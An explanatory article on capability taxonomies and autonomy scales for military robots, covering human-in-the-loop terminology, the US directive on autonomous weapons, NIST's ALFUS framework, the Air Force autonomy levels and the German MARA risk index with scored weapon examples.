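# Capability taxonomies for military robots and the threshold of autonomous lethal action

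## What a capability list for a military robot records

A capability taxonomy for military robots is a list of separate abilities, such as finding a target, planning a route or coordinating with other machines, used to describe, code or score a robot or weapon. Engineers, researchers and governments have drawn up such lists since about 2000, some to write requirements for new machines and others to judge when a weapon has become autonomous in the use of lethal force. That judgment also requires an autonomy threshold, which is a point on a scale, or a set of abilities, at which a system counts as an autonomous weapon.

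No such threshold is generally accepted. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 more than 120 countries met in Geneva and failed to agree on binding rules. Mother Jones reported in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) that nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt such rules quickly, while arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The delegates gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which may be optional.

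### One attack, step by step

Many entries on these lists correspond to steps in an attack. A loitering munition, for example, is a weapon that circles over an area, looks for a target and destroys itself in striking it. A crew might launch one over a stretch of road where they expect enemy air-defence vehicles.

The attack starts with a search. Before launch, a person normally sets the search area, how long the weapon may spend there and what kind of object it should look for. Once the weapon is in the air, a pilot can steer it over a video link, or an autopilot can fly a search pattern alone. Detection means distinguishing an object from the background in the camera image. An operator can do this by watching a screen, and software can do it by picking out shapes, heat or movement. Classification sorts the object into a kind, such as a tracked vehicle rather than a lorry. Identification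 is narrower and usually harder, since it means establishing that this is an air-defence vehicle and that it belongs to the enemy. Automatic target recognition programs can do some or all of this work. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these programs as already routine in Ukraine.

If three vehicles are in view, someone or something has to rank them. A software rule can put a radar ahead of a supply lorry, or a commander can choose without a preset rule. This step ends when one vehicle is the target.

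The strike includes approving the attack, timing it and guiding the final dive. A person may approve the attack while the machine does the rest. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. The strike destroys the munition, so a second drone or some other sensor has to record the result. An analyst or a program then judges from the pictures whether the crew should send another munition.

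People currently do much of this work. CSIS counts three to six people for a single hit by a first-person-view drone, a small craft that a pilot flies through its camera. They include the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The practical reasons for moving steps from the crew to the machine are that this arrangement needs many people and depends on a radio link that jamming, terrain or distance can cut.

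### The abilities

Sensing is the ability to perceive the surroundings through devices such as cameras, radar and microphones. Target assessment covers detecting, classifying, identifying and ranking possible targets. Some lists give each of these its own entry and others treat them as one ability, which matters a lot when the entries are added up into a score.

Planning and objective-setting are easy to confuse. A machine plans when it works out a route or sequence of actions to pursue a given goal, and it sets objectives when it chooses or changes the goal. If the munition over the road flies around a jammer to reach the air-defence vehicles, it is planning. If it abandons the vehicles to go after a command post that its software has rated as more valuable, it has set an objective. Its crew may learn of the change only afterwards.

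Collective action means coordination among machines. Three munitions attacking three vehicles, for example, might coordinate so that each dives on a different one. A group of robots that coordinates this way, with no person directing each one, is a swarm. A few lists also include self-proliferation, in which a system makes further working copies of itself, in software or hardware, without a person ordering each copy. The attack on the road does not involve self-proliferation.

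### In, on or out of the loop

A separate set of terms describes the human role in an attack. When a human is "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. When a human is "on the loop", the machine attacks unless a person vetoes it. When a human is "out of the loop", no person takes part in the attack once the weapon is running.

A few lines of code could determine how much control an operator has over the munition over the road. Once it finds a vehicle, it can keep circling until the operator approves a strike, signal that it will dive in ten seconds unless the operator presses a key, or dive with no signal at all. The operator's control can also change in mid-flight, because an operator who loses the radio link can no longer veto a strike, whatever the weapon's official category.

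These terms have become politically sensitive. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV in June, quotes the new text as anticipating a shift from systems with a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which means a human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The two statements do not strictly conflict, since the doctrine concerns the future and the reply concerns the present, but how much the reply guarantees depends on which decisions the department regards as critical.

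A person in the loop may have little control over an attack. An operator may, for example, see only a box around a blur and have two seconds to press a key to approve the attack. Many critics of autonomous weapons therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which requires a person to understand each attack and be able to direct or stop it, not just formally approve it. The US government instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an August 2018 white paper, it explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no one level suits every weapon and situation. A commander can exercise this judgment without operating the weapon, by deciding hours earlier where, when and why to send it. The obvious objection is that the commander has not seen the target that the weapon will hit.

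Neither phrase names an ability of the machine, so neither fits easily on a capability list. But a list can record whether the controls allow operators to understand the system. The Pentagon's requirements for such controls include an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's state, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

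The loop terms capture only one of the things people mean by autonomy. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman then at the Center for a New American Security, separated three: the relationship between human and machine (in, on or out of the loop), the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision people have handed over to it. He described complexity as a spectrum. "Automatic" devices, such as a trip wire, have a simple mechanical response, "automated" ones follow more elaborate rules, and "autonomous" ones learn or behave in ways nobody could predict directly from the code. He acknowledged that the boundaries between these categories are unclear.

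A landmine shows that human involvement, the complexity of the machine and the kind of decision it automates can vary independently. Once someone has armed the mine, no human is in or on the loop. Its mechanism is about as simple as a toaster's, and a toaster also runs without anyone's approval, but the mine's switch determines whether to blow up whatever has stepped on it. A self-driving car is far more complex than either, yet a person still chooses where it goes, may be able to take the wheel, and has not given it the task of using force against anyone. The mine and the car can't sensibly be placed on a single scale of autonomy, because the mine ranks higher by the absence of a human and the car ranks higher by complexity.

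Scharre calls the dimensions independent, which seems right in that any combination is possible. In practice they are likely to move together, because armies will be more willing to hand a difficult decision to a machine that can handle it. His examples from 2015 show that autonomy can be uneven across tasks. Highly automated aircraft such as the Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone, could already take off, land and fly between points unaided while people made the mission-level decisions. An aircraft out of radio contact could strike preprogrammed fixed targets, but hitting a target of opportunity would still have required a human in the loop.

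He concluded that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term and that it is better to ask which tasks a person does and which a machine does. The CSIS paper, written eleven years later, uses the term inconsistently, which rather supports his view. It says at one point that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but the same sentence calls the V2U "fully autonomous", and a later passage says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. A list of functions, each marked "person" or "machine", would give a reader more information about the V2U than either description.

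### The American definition and the critical functions

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting and engaging a target means choosing it and using force against it. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, was "a human operator". Dropping "human" does not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

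In Scharre's terms, this definition combines the human-machine relationship with the type of decision and leaves out complexity. It also sets a lower threshold for autonomy than the loop vocabulary might suggest, because a weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous even though the operator can override it.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows it to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, but the operator must decide what to hit. A specific target group means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not every tank of a given model.

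The munition over the road can therefore fall into either category, depending on how the crew uses it. If they send it against four vehicles that a reconnaissance drone filmed ten minutes earlier, they are using it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If they send the same munition with the same software to hit any air-defence vehicle of a certain model that it finds there, they are using it as an autonomous one. The two definitions also don't quite match, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what someone intends it to do. Homing missiles that lock on after launch raise the same difficulty. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Mines, on a plain reading, select targets without further intervention, but the department excluded them from the directive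 by name.

A new version of the directive may be on its way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was worried a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. In July, the law and policy journal Just Security argued for tighter definitions without a wholesale overhaul, because people routinely confuse the directive's categories. The deadline passed in early September. Press coverage up to the start of December contains no report of a new version, although one could exist without having been reported.

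The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition, based on what it calls critical functions: selecting a target and attacking it. It considers a weapon autonomous if it performs both without human intervention, whatever else the weapon does alone. The Red Cross takes "select" broadly enough to cover searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and people who have tried to classify real weapons have found the word hard to define precisely. In practice, a list-maker can use the definition to decide which entries matter for the threshold. Navigation, take-off and refuelling can all be automatic without making a weapon autonomous in this sense.

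### Describing abilities and fixing a threshold

Whether a munition can track a moving vehicle without an operator's input is a factual question, and two engineers with access to the weapon should agree on the answer. Where to put the threshold depends on its purpose. The Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses. The Pentagon wants to know which projects need closer review by senior officials. The Chinese and British governments have used definitions based on abilities such as understanding orders or changing goals, which leave many more weapons below the threshold. All four could accept the same description of a weapon and still classify it differently.

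American policy defines autonomous weapons and separately sets out which of them need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three before fielding. A gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles under an operator's supervision meets the definition but is exempt from the review. The exemptions also cover supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review unless an exemption covers it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review requirement in cases of urgent military need.

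When the revised directive came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, considers the exemptions and the waiver loopholes that survived from 2012. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's statement in 2019 that no weapon had so far been required to undergo the review. That could mean either that the United States was developing no weapon that crossed the threshold, or that the department had written the definition and the exemptions in a way that left its existing projects outside the review.

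## US engineering scales, from one ladder to several axes

The Pentagon's directive sorts weapons into two main classes, autonomous and semi-autonomous. Engineers had been developing finer scales for decades, mainly to describe how a person and a computer share a job. The best-known early scale is a ladder of ten levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published it in 1978 in a study of remote-controlled undersea robots.

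On the bottom rung, a person works out the whole job and the computer carries it out. A little higher, the computer lists the options and then recommends one. On the fifth rung it acts on its choice if the person approves, and on the sixth it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From the seventh rung up, the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the rungs differ mostly in what the person learns afterwards. The computer may always report what it did, report only when asked, or decide for itself whether to report. On the tenth and highest rung, it also decides whether to do the job.

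In the loop vocabulary, the fifth rung puts a human in the loop, the sixth puts a human on the loop, and the higher rungs leave humans out of the loop. The ladder works well for a single decision, such as whether the munition over the road should dive, but less well for the whole attack, because the munition may search on the seventh rung and wait for approval to strike on the fifth. The rungs also don't measure how hard a task is, so a thermostat and a missile-defence gun can be on the same one.

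### The Air Force's eleven levels

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tried to fix this for drones in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002), which sets out a chart of Autonomous Control Levels from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, a fully autonomous one. The chart describes each level under four headings: observe, orient, decide and act. These come from a model of how fighter pilots think, which suited a team that was trying to write software to do a pilot's thinking.

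| Level | Name | What the aircraft or group does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Follows the commands of a pilot on the ground |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Flies a plan loaded before take-off |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Checks its own condition and accepts new plans in flight |
| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults and events | Compensates for most control failures and turns back if it can't finish |
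| 4 | Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Replans its own flight path when circumstances change |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Carries out a group plan that people have assigned |
| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Receives a group goal and plans flight paths jointly |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Estimates where the enemy is heading and plans individual tasks |
| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infers enemy tactics, recognises targets and picks targets of opportunity |
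| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Infers enemy strategy and spreads tactical planning and target choice across the group |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Does the job with little guidance, coordinating as necessary |

The columns show what changes from one level to the next. At level 4, the aircraft observes partly through data sent by friendly forces, orients itself by a tactical plan and rules of engagement assigned by people, decides on a new flight path if something goes wrong, and acts alone. Coordination among vehicles begins at level 5, halfway up the chart. At that level, the aircraft's own sensors also detect the others in its group, its assigned plan is a group plan, and it decides how to avoid collisions. Swarm awareness begins at level 9, where the group's members divide the planning among themselves and each sets its own tactical goals.

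*A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) classes the chart as an ordinal scale, which ranks systems without measuring the distance between them. An aircraft at level 8 is not twice as autonomous as one at level 4. The order also assumes that abilities occur together, which is a more serious problem for judging weapons. Levels 5 to 9 all presuppose a group, and the choice of targets appears only at levels 8 and 9, so a lone weapon that chooses its own targets doesn't fit well at any level.

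### NIST's three axes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, began holding workshops on robot autonomy in 2003. People from more than 20 civilian and military government organisations presented their needs at the first. Seventeen workshops later, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) set out what the group had agreed on and listed the many points still unresolved.

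They illustrate the case for more than one axis with a washing machine. It needs no human help during a cycle, but that alone doesn't make it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore rates a machine on three axes:

- Human independence covers matters such as the share of mission time that people spend interacting with the machine, the share of the plan that they write beforehand, and whether they give it a mission, a route or individual control movements.
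- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks and vehicles, the amount of collaboration, and how much replanning the machine must do as it goes.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, jamming, decoys and enemy fire.

Huang and colleagues use "level of autonomy" only for the human-independence axis and treat the other two axes as context. They describe a few reference points from 0 to 10 on each axis and leave individual programmes to define the levels they need.

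| Score | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost no human interaction | Missions for teams of teams, with all planning in real time | Fewest workable choices, most change and risk |
| 7 | People set strategic goals and interact 6–35% of the time | Team missions with a lot of real-time planning | Highly dynamic, complex and adversarial |
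| 4 | People set tactical goals, approve decisions and interact 36–65% of the time | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple |
| 1 | People decide, set waypoints and interact 66–95% of the time | Single skills or subsystem tasks | Static and simple |
| 0 | Remote control | The simplest tasks | Static and simple |

The group's most mathematical proposal measures the environment by dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would achieve its task. In the middle of a flat field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If only one direction in eight leads through the rubble, the ratio is 8, and if none does, it is infinite. The ratio does not measure how hard the right choice is to carry out. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble may both have a ratio of 1, so the group added a separate grade for difficulty.

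To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it into subtasks, rates each on every relevant metric, and takes a weighted average. In the group's example, a robot on route reconnaissance has to move to a standoff position. This subtask scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8

The calculation divides by the number of metrics. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights and give about 7.1. With the group's method, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a scale that stops at 10. The group lists whether the weights should add up to one as an open question, and elsewhere it permits only weights of zero and one for now.

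Averaging can also hide a weakness. A machine that perceives badly can't support complex tactical behaviour, however good its planning software, so Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of the two scores in such cases. They also think that combining the three axes into a single number probably oversimplifies. A machine that scores 5 on each axis has the same total, 15, as one that scores 2 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 8 for independence, and they leave open whether that total is useful.

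### One munition on both scales

Suppose the crew sends the munition over the road to hit any air-defence vehicle of a certain model. It flies for 40 minutes, and the operator steers it for four of them. It then searches on its own, flies around a jammer, recognises a vehicle and dives without requesting approval. It does not communicate with other munitions.

On the Air Force chart, flying around the jammer is level 4, and recognising a target and choosing to attack it is level 8. But the munition has none of the group abilities of levels 5 to 7. A rater who requires a weapon to meet every lower level first would therefore rate it 4, while one who goes by its most advanced ability would rate it 8. With either rating, the munition is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, because it selects and engages a target by itself. A group of unarmed drones that jointly plan how to photograph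 a valley would reach level 6 without being a weapon.

It is unclear whether ALFUS covers the munition. Huang and colleagues include unmanned aircraft and "unattended munitions" but exclude missiles, rockets and artillery, and a loitering munition has features of both an aircraft and a missile. If it counts as an aircraft, its mission scores about 4, because it is a single vehicle with limited replanning, and its environment scores about 7, because the enemy moves and jams. Human independence is harder to score. The operator interacts for 10% of the mission, which suggests a score of 7, but the crew assigned a tactical goal, which suggests 4. An equal weighting gives 5.5.

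Suppose the crew switches on a setting that makes the munition wait for approval, and the operator takes six seconds to give it. The weapon has moved from human-out-of-the-loop to human-in-the-loop. Yet the operator's share of mission time has barely changed, so that score stays at 7. The crew still sets a tactical goal, so the second score stays at 4. An evaluator could raise the unapproved version's second score to 6 because nobody approves its decision, but the axis would still move by only one point. If the enemy switched off the jammer and parked the vehicles, the environmental score might fall by three.

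One of the ALFUS metrics may even give lower scores to weapons that act more independently. It ranks machines by how well they communicate with people, with negotiation at the top, requests for an operator's approval in the middle, and reliance on humans to decide what to communicate at the bottom. A munition that strikes without communicating has no obvious place on that scale, and an evaluator could reasonably score it below one that requests approval first.

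### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defence, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy altogether in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found many of the Pentagon-funded studies of these levels unhelpful to designers and in some ways counterproductive. Levels draw attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. They also imply that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a drone may hold its course unaided while a person interprets its pictures, and this division of labour may be quite different an hour later.

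The Board thought the trouble began with a misreading of Sheridan's early work, which provided a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Most of the armed services' roadmaps appeared to rely on popular versions of that work, and planners had treated its levels as milestones of increasing difficulty. Programmes then pursued the functions needed to reach a level, and the armed forces ended up with brittle designs and extra staff to make up for their shortcomings.

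The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three points of view instead of using levels. First, they would list the decisions made by the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and allocate each to a person, a computer or both. Second, they would do this separately for the start, middle and end of a mission. Third, they would consider five trade-offs, such as the one between software that performs best in expected conditions and software that copes with surprises. The Board offered this as a starting point, and it needed work. The report's table gives "impact" the meaning that its text gives "perspectives", and vice versa.

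The argument about simultaneous levels seems right for scales that give a whole vehicle one label, but it is much weaker against scales that label each function. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, a report on a test station for drone operators, had already defined separate levels for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing imagery and controlling weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly describes plans for drone wingmen that would fly with varying independence but need a person's consent to use weapons. The ALFUS group also allowed evaluators to score individual tasks and recognised that scores could change during a mission.

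The claim that levels led to bad designs is harder to judge. The Board relied on what its members saw in the armed services and did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't. Some of the problems could have had other causes, including the rushed wartime deployments that the same report describes. The more modest claim that a higher level is not always an improvement has better support. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, includes a chapter arguing that for many tasks the best solution combines human and autonomous control.

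The Board was also not neutral, because the Pentagon had asked it to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively. One of its complaints about levels was that they increased commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. It answered those fears by saying that humans supervise all systems to some degree and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. That is true if the limits a programmer writes into the software count as supervision, but in that sense people also supervise landmines, so the statement doesn't help decide which weapons have crossed a threshold. Four months later, the Pentagon issued the first version of its directive, which used no levels and based its definition on selecting and engaging targets.

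### The case for a common measure

People who buy and test drones can reasonably reply to the Board that they have to write something in the contract. According to Huang and colleagues, military users had struggled for years to find a common way to state requirements. They wanted a short version that senior decision-makers could understand and a detailed one that testers could check. A demand that software balance efficiency against thoroughness satisfies neither group, because nobody can say when the software has failed to meet it.

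AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, argues in its guidance on measures that programme managers need precise, repeatable ones to know whether a system meets its requirements and whether its design has to change. They can draw on long experience when measuring speed or range, but they have no historical measures for perceiving, reasoning and deciding. *Autonomy Measures for Robots*, an earlier paper from the NIST effort by Huang, Messina and colleagues, also started from the lack of any accepted measure of how autonomous a robot is.

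A common measure creates a risk that developers will improve the number without improving the machine. Gyagenda and Roth give the example of California's disengagement rate, which regulators use to assess self-driving cars. A company can lower it by testing on easy roads in good weather. The ALFUS measure of human intervention time looks open to the same abuse, because a contractor could improve the score by giving operators fewer chances to intervene.

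They propose testing each ability against the requirements of a particular task. For reliability, they divide the permitted variance of the error by the observed variance, and score the ability as zero if the observed variance exceeds the permitted variance. If a tracker may have a variance of 4 square metres and achieves 2, it scores 2, and if it achieves only 5, it scores 0. This gives testers the pass mark they need for each function without the single label for the whole vehicle that the Board objected to. The method would be useful for testing the munition's tracking software, but a pass would not establish that anyone should let the munition strike unsupervised.

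### Current use and what the frameworks measure

Public documents do not make clear whether any US programme office still rates its drones on Sheridan's ladder, the Air Force chart or ALFUS in 2025 and 2026. The Army's Future Combat Systems, the large programme that the ALFUS group worked with most closely, ended in 2009. The ALFUS vocabulary has been used more widely than its scores, and had entered industry standards and a Pentagon safety guide by 2007. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) reported that the Department of Defense still did not consistently use a common definition of autonomy.

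Recent official descriptions tend to be organized by function. AFRL, the laboratory where Clough drew up his chart, describes its work on command software under headings such as making sense of information and managing sensors (AFRL 2025). Individual functions can still have a ladder of levels. According to a U.S. Air Force vision document, many functions will operate at varying levels, from fully manual control through recommendations to supervision by a human on the loop, which is close to Sheridan and Verplank's sequence.

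New scales also keep appearing. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them from the drone company Exyn, proposed another set of levels for aircraft while acknowledging that they were adding to the many scales published since about 2002. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, uses "levels of autonomy" differently, to mean the decision-making freedom that commanders already delegate under policy, standing rules or tactical orders.

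In *A review of robotics taxonomies in terms of form and structure*, Redfield (2021) of the Naval Research Laboratory calls robotics taxonomies "deeply fragmented". She compares roboticists to biologists who have no classification of species and so cannot tell one another which organism they studied.

Gyagenda and Roth summarise two reviews of autonomy measures. In the first, Insaurralde and Lane examined 20 frameworks in 2012 and found that they focused most on a machine's capabilities, followed by its mission, its interaction with people and its environment. The most common capabilities were problem solving, control of movement, perception, communication, acquisition and self-preservation. Only a quarter of the frameworks covered the machine, mission and environment together.

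In the second, Clothier, Williams and Perez tried ten frameworks, including the Air Force chart and ALFUS, on six unmanned aircraft. Four could classify all six aircraft, and only one could do so unambiguously. That framework did not distinguish aircraft with unsupervised capabilities from those with supervised capabilities or those under pure remote control, which is about the most important distinction for identifying autonomous weapons.

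Some measures would not distinguish a human's decision to attack from any other command. A 1991 approach rated a robot as more autonomous the fewer commands it needed and the less data it sent back for interpretation. As Gyagenda and Roth point out, this treats all commands as equally important, so an order to fire would count no more than an order to turn left.

These scales were not designed to mark a legal or moral line. In ALFUS, rules of engagement are one of the factors that make a mission complex, along with bandwidth and power, and lethality is one of several functions an evaluator counts. Like ALFUS, Scharre uses three dimensions, but one of his is the type of decision handed to the machine, which ALFUS has no axis for. Researchers who wanted to judge weapons by the danger of their autonomy had to build scales for that purpose, such as the German risk index MARA in 2015.

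## The German autonomy risk index of 2015

The Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) is a formula that combines fourteen characteristics of a weapon into one score. Marcel Dickow, Anja Dahlmann, Christian Alwardt, Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig, from four German institutions, developed it with funding from the German foreign ministry. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin published it in December 2015, in a working paper series that the institute does not review.

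In April 2015, Germany told the other CCW members that it would not accept an autonomous system alone deciding to use force, but nobody had settled which weapons this ruled out. Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, wanted to give diplomats a number to debate. They saw autonomy as a matter of degree and thought it pointless to sort weapons into "automatic" and "autonomous" ones. They proposed that governments instead score many weapons, compare the results and agree on a maximum score.

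In MARA, "risk" combines how little control people keep over a weapon with the weapon's military potential, which may affect international stability. A fast aircraft with a large payload therefore carries some risk even when a pilot flies it. This definition accounts for most of the index's odd results.

### Fourteen characteristics in five groups

A rater gives the weapon between 1 and 10 points for each characteristic:

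- Physical characteristics: how far the weapon can travel, how long it can stay active without maintenance, and its top speed.
- Armament: the range of the weapon it carries, the lethal radius, and the number of effective shots before someone has to rearm it.
- Human relevance: how much control people have while it operates. This group has only one characteristic.
- Information processing: how much of the surrounding sphere the sensors cover, how many kinds of sensor there are, how well the machine interacts with its environment, and how abstract an order it can carry out.
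- Exposition, meaning exposure to hacking: the distance from which an attacker could reach the communication link, how directional the link is, and how good its encryption is.

The index includes the last group because an enemy who takes over a weapon could turn it on its owner's troops or on civilians. If a weapon has several links, only the most exposed one counts.

The paper's summary mentions fifteen characteristics, but its main text and scales contain fourteen. The missing one may be the number of hours developers spend on debugging before fielding the weapon, a second measure of human relevance that Dickow and colleagues considered but left for future work.

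Three characteristics count more than the others because they bear most directly on autonomy. Their scales are as follows, slightly abridged.

| Score | Human control | Interaction with the environment | Mission tasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person pilots it from a remote cockpit | Can turn but not travel | Attacks indiscriminately |
| 2 | Person steers with a joystick and assistance systems | Can turn and travel | Attacks only targets that people have marked, by laser or coordinates |
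| 3 | Person sets lines of movement | Can safeguard its movement | Finds targets by emissions such as radar or heat |
| 4 | Person sets areas of movement | Recognises and avoids obstacles | Distinguishes friend from foe |
| 5 | Machine recognises the target; person chooses, prioritises and attacks | Plans and chooses its route | Distinguishes basic classes of object |
| 6 | Machine also chooses | Follows additional rules, like Google's self-driving car | Classifies objects in detail |
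| 7 | Machine also prioritises; person attacks | Classifies obstacles and adapts its behaviour | Classifies objects reliably, even under camouflage |
| 8 | Machine also attacks; person can veto | Recognises and classifies objects and people | Identifies targets by their behaviour |
| 9 | Person can only abort the whole mission | Adapts its rules by machine learning | Also prioritises targets tactically |
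| 10 | No human control | Takes strategic decisions with "strong" AI | Also prioritises targets strategically |

The American definition of an autonomous weapon falls between levels 7 and 8 on the human-control scale, where the machine starts to attack without waiting for a person. But the bottom four levels are about steering and the top six are about targets, so a vehicle that a soldier drives with a joystick while its gun fires automatically could get a 2 or an 8. The Defense Science Board had raised this problem with giving a whole vehicle one level in 2012.

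The mission-tasking scale is meant to measure how much an operator has to specify in advance. A weapon scores high if an operator can order it to "destroy mission-relevant targets" and leave the rest to the software. Dickow and colleagues used the scale as a stand-in for the quality of the artificial intelligence, which they couldn't measure directly because weapons differ so much in hardware and software, much of which is secret.

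### The formula and the 50% threshold

The MARA score adds up all fourteen characteristics and then adds the three in the table again, multiplied by a weighting factor *n*:

MARA = sum of all fourteen + *n* × (human control + interaction with the environment + mission tasking)

The maximum is 140 + 30*n*, which is 170 when *n* is 1 and 200 when *n* is 2. Dickow and colleagues allowed *n* to be any whole number from 1 upwards and recommended 1, so that the three characteristics count double.

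Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1990s that dives on radar transmitters, shows how the sum works. It has a range of 500 km and a 32 kg warhead. It gets 13 points for its physical characteristics (5 + 3 + 5) and 11 for armament (5 + 5 + 1). Human control adds 9, because once Harpy is in the air a person can at most abort the mission. Information processing adds 12 (4 + 2 + 3 + 3) and exposure 20 (7 + 8 + 5). These come to 65. The three weighted characteristics then count a second time:

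65 + (9 + 3 + 3) = 80

80 ÷ 170 = 47.1%

Dickow and colleagues proposed a threshold of 50%, which they called "as simple as it is arbitrary" and offered as a starting point for discussion. A weapon that reached it would only deserve a closer look at whether regulation was prudent, not a ban. Elsewhere, however, they describe the eventual threshold as the acceptable maximum, above which a weapon is too risky to field. A threshold for review can reasonably be much lower than one for a ban, and they don't explain how a government would move from the first to the second.

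The paper also wrongly equates 50% with 90 points when *n* is 1 and 105 when *n* is 2. The correct figures are 85 (half of 170) and 100 (half of 200). The printed figures would be right for an index with fifteen characteristics, whose maxima would be 180 and 210, so they may be left over from an earlier draft. The mistake doesn't change which weapons pass, because the lowest-scoring weapon above the threshold has exactly 90 points.

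### Eleven weapons

Dickow and colleagues scored nine cases that they considered relevant to the debate and two others, a landmine and a piloted fighter, that they included to test the formula. Two of the eleven cases are groups of machines, and the researchers scored each group as a single weapon.

| Weapon | Human control | Interaction | Mission tasking | Other eleven, total | MARA score | Share of 170 |
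|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS, future US carrier-based combat drone | 8 | 7 | 5 | 67 | 107 | 62.9% |
| Robot insects, swarm of 50 (hypothetical) | 9 | 9 | 7 | 51 | 101 | 59.4% |
| Robot insect, single (hypothetical) | 9 | 8 | 6 | 44 | 90 | 52.9% |
| Eurofighter, piloted fighter (test case) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 69 | 83 | 48.8% |
| CARACaS, swarm of 10 armed boats | 8 | 6 | 3 | 47 | 81 | 47.6% |
| Harpy, loitering munition | 9 | 3 | 3 | 50 | 80 | 47.1% |
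| MQ-9 Reaper, remotely piloted drone | 2 | 3 | 2 | 58 | 72 | 42.4% |
| Guardium, uncrewed ground vehicle | 3 | 4 | 3 | 50 | 70 | 41.2% |
| CARACaS, single boat | 4 | 4 | 3 | 44 | 66 | 38.8% |
| Phalanx, shipboard anti-missile gun | 9 | 1 | 3 | 35 | 61 | 35.9% |
| Anti-personnel mine (test case) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 42 | 24.7% |

The totals follow from the scores, but the paper has a few more minor errors. Its ranking table gives the mine's percentage as 27.71 and swaps the sizes of the two swarms. Another table lists a smaller lethal radius for the single boat and therefore gives it 65 points.

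Three cases score above 50%, and nobody had fielded any of them in 2015. For UCLASS, a real US Navy programme, Dickow and colleagues scored an imagined successor to the X-47B demonstrator aircraft. They assumed that it could dogfight, choose targets based on fairly abstract orders and stop transmitting when it needed to hide. The robot insect, which would fly into a bunker and poison one person, was further from reality. Their description of it rested mostly on a research tender for small, fast drones from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

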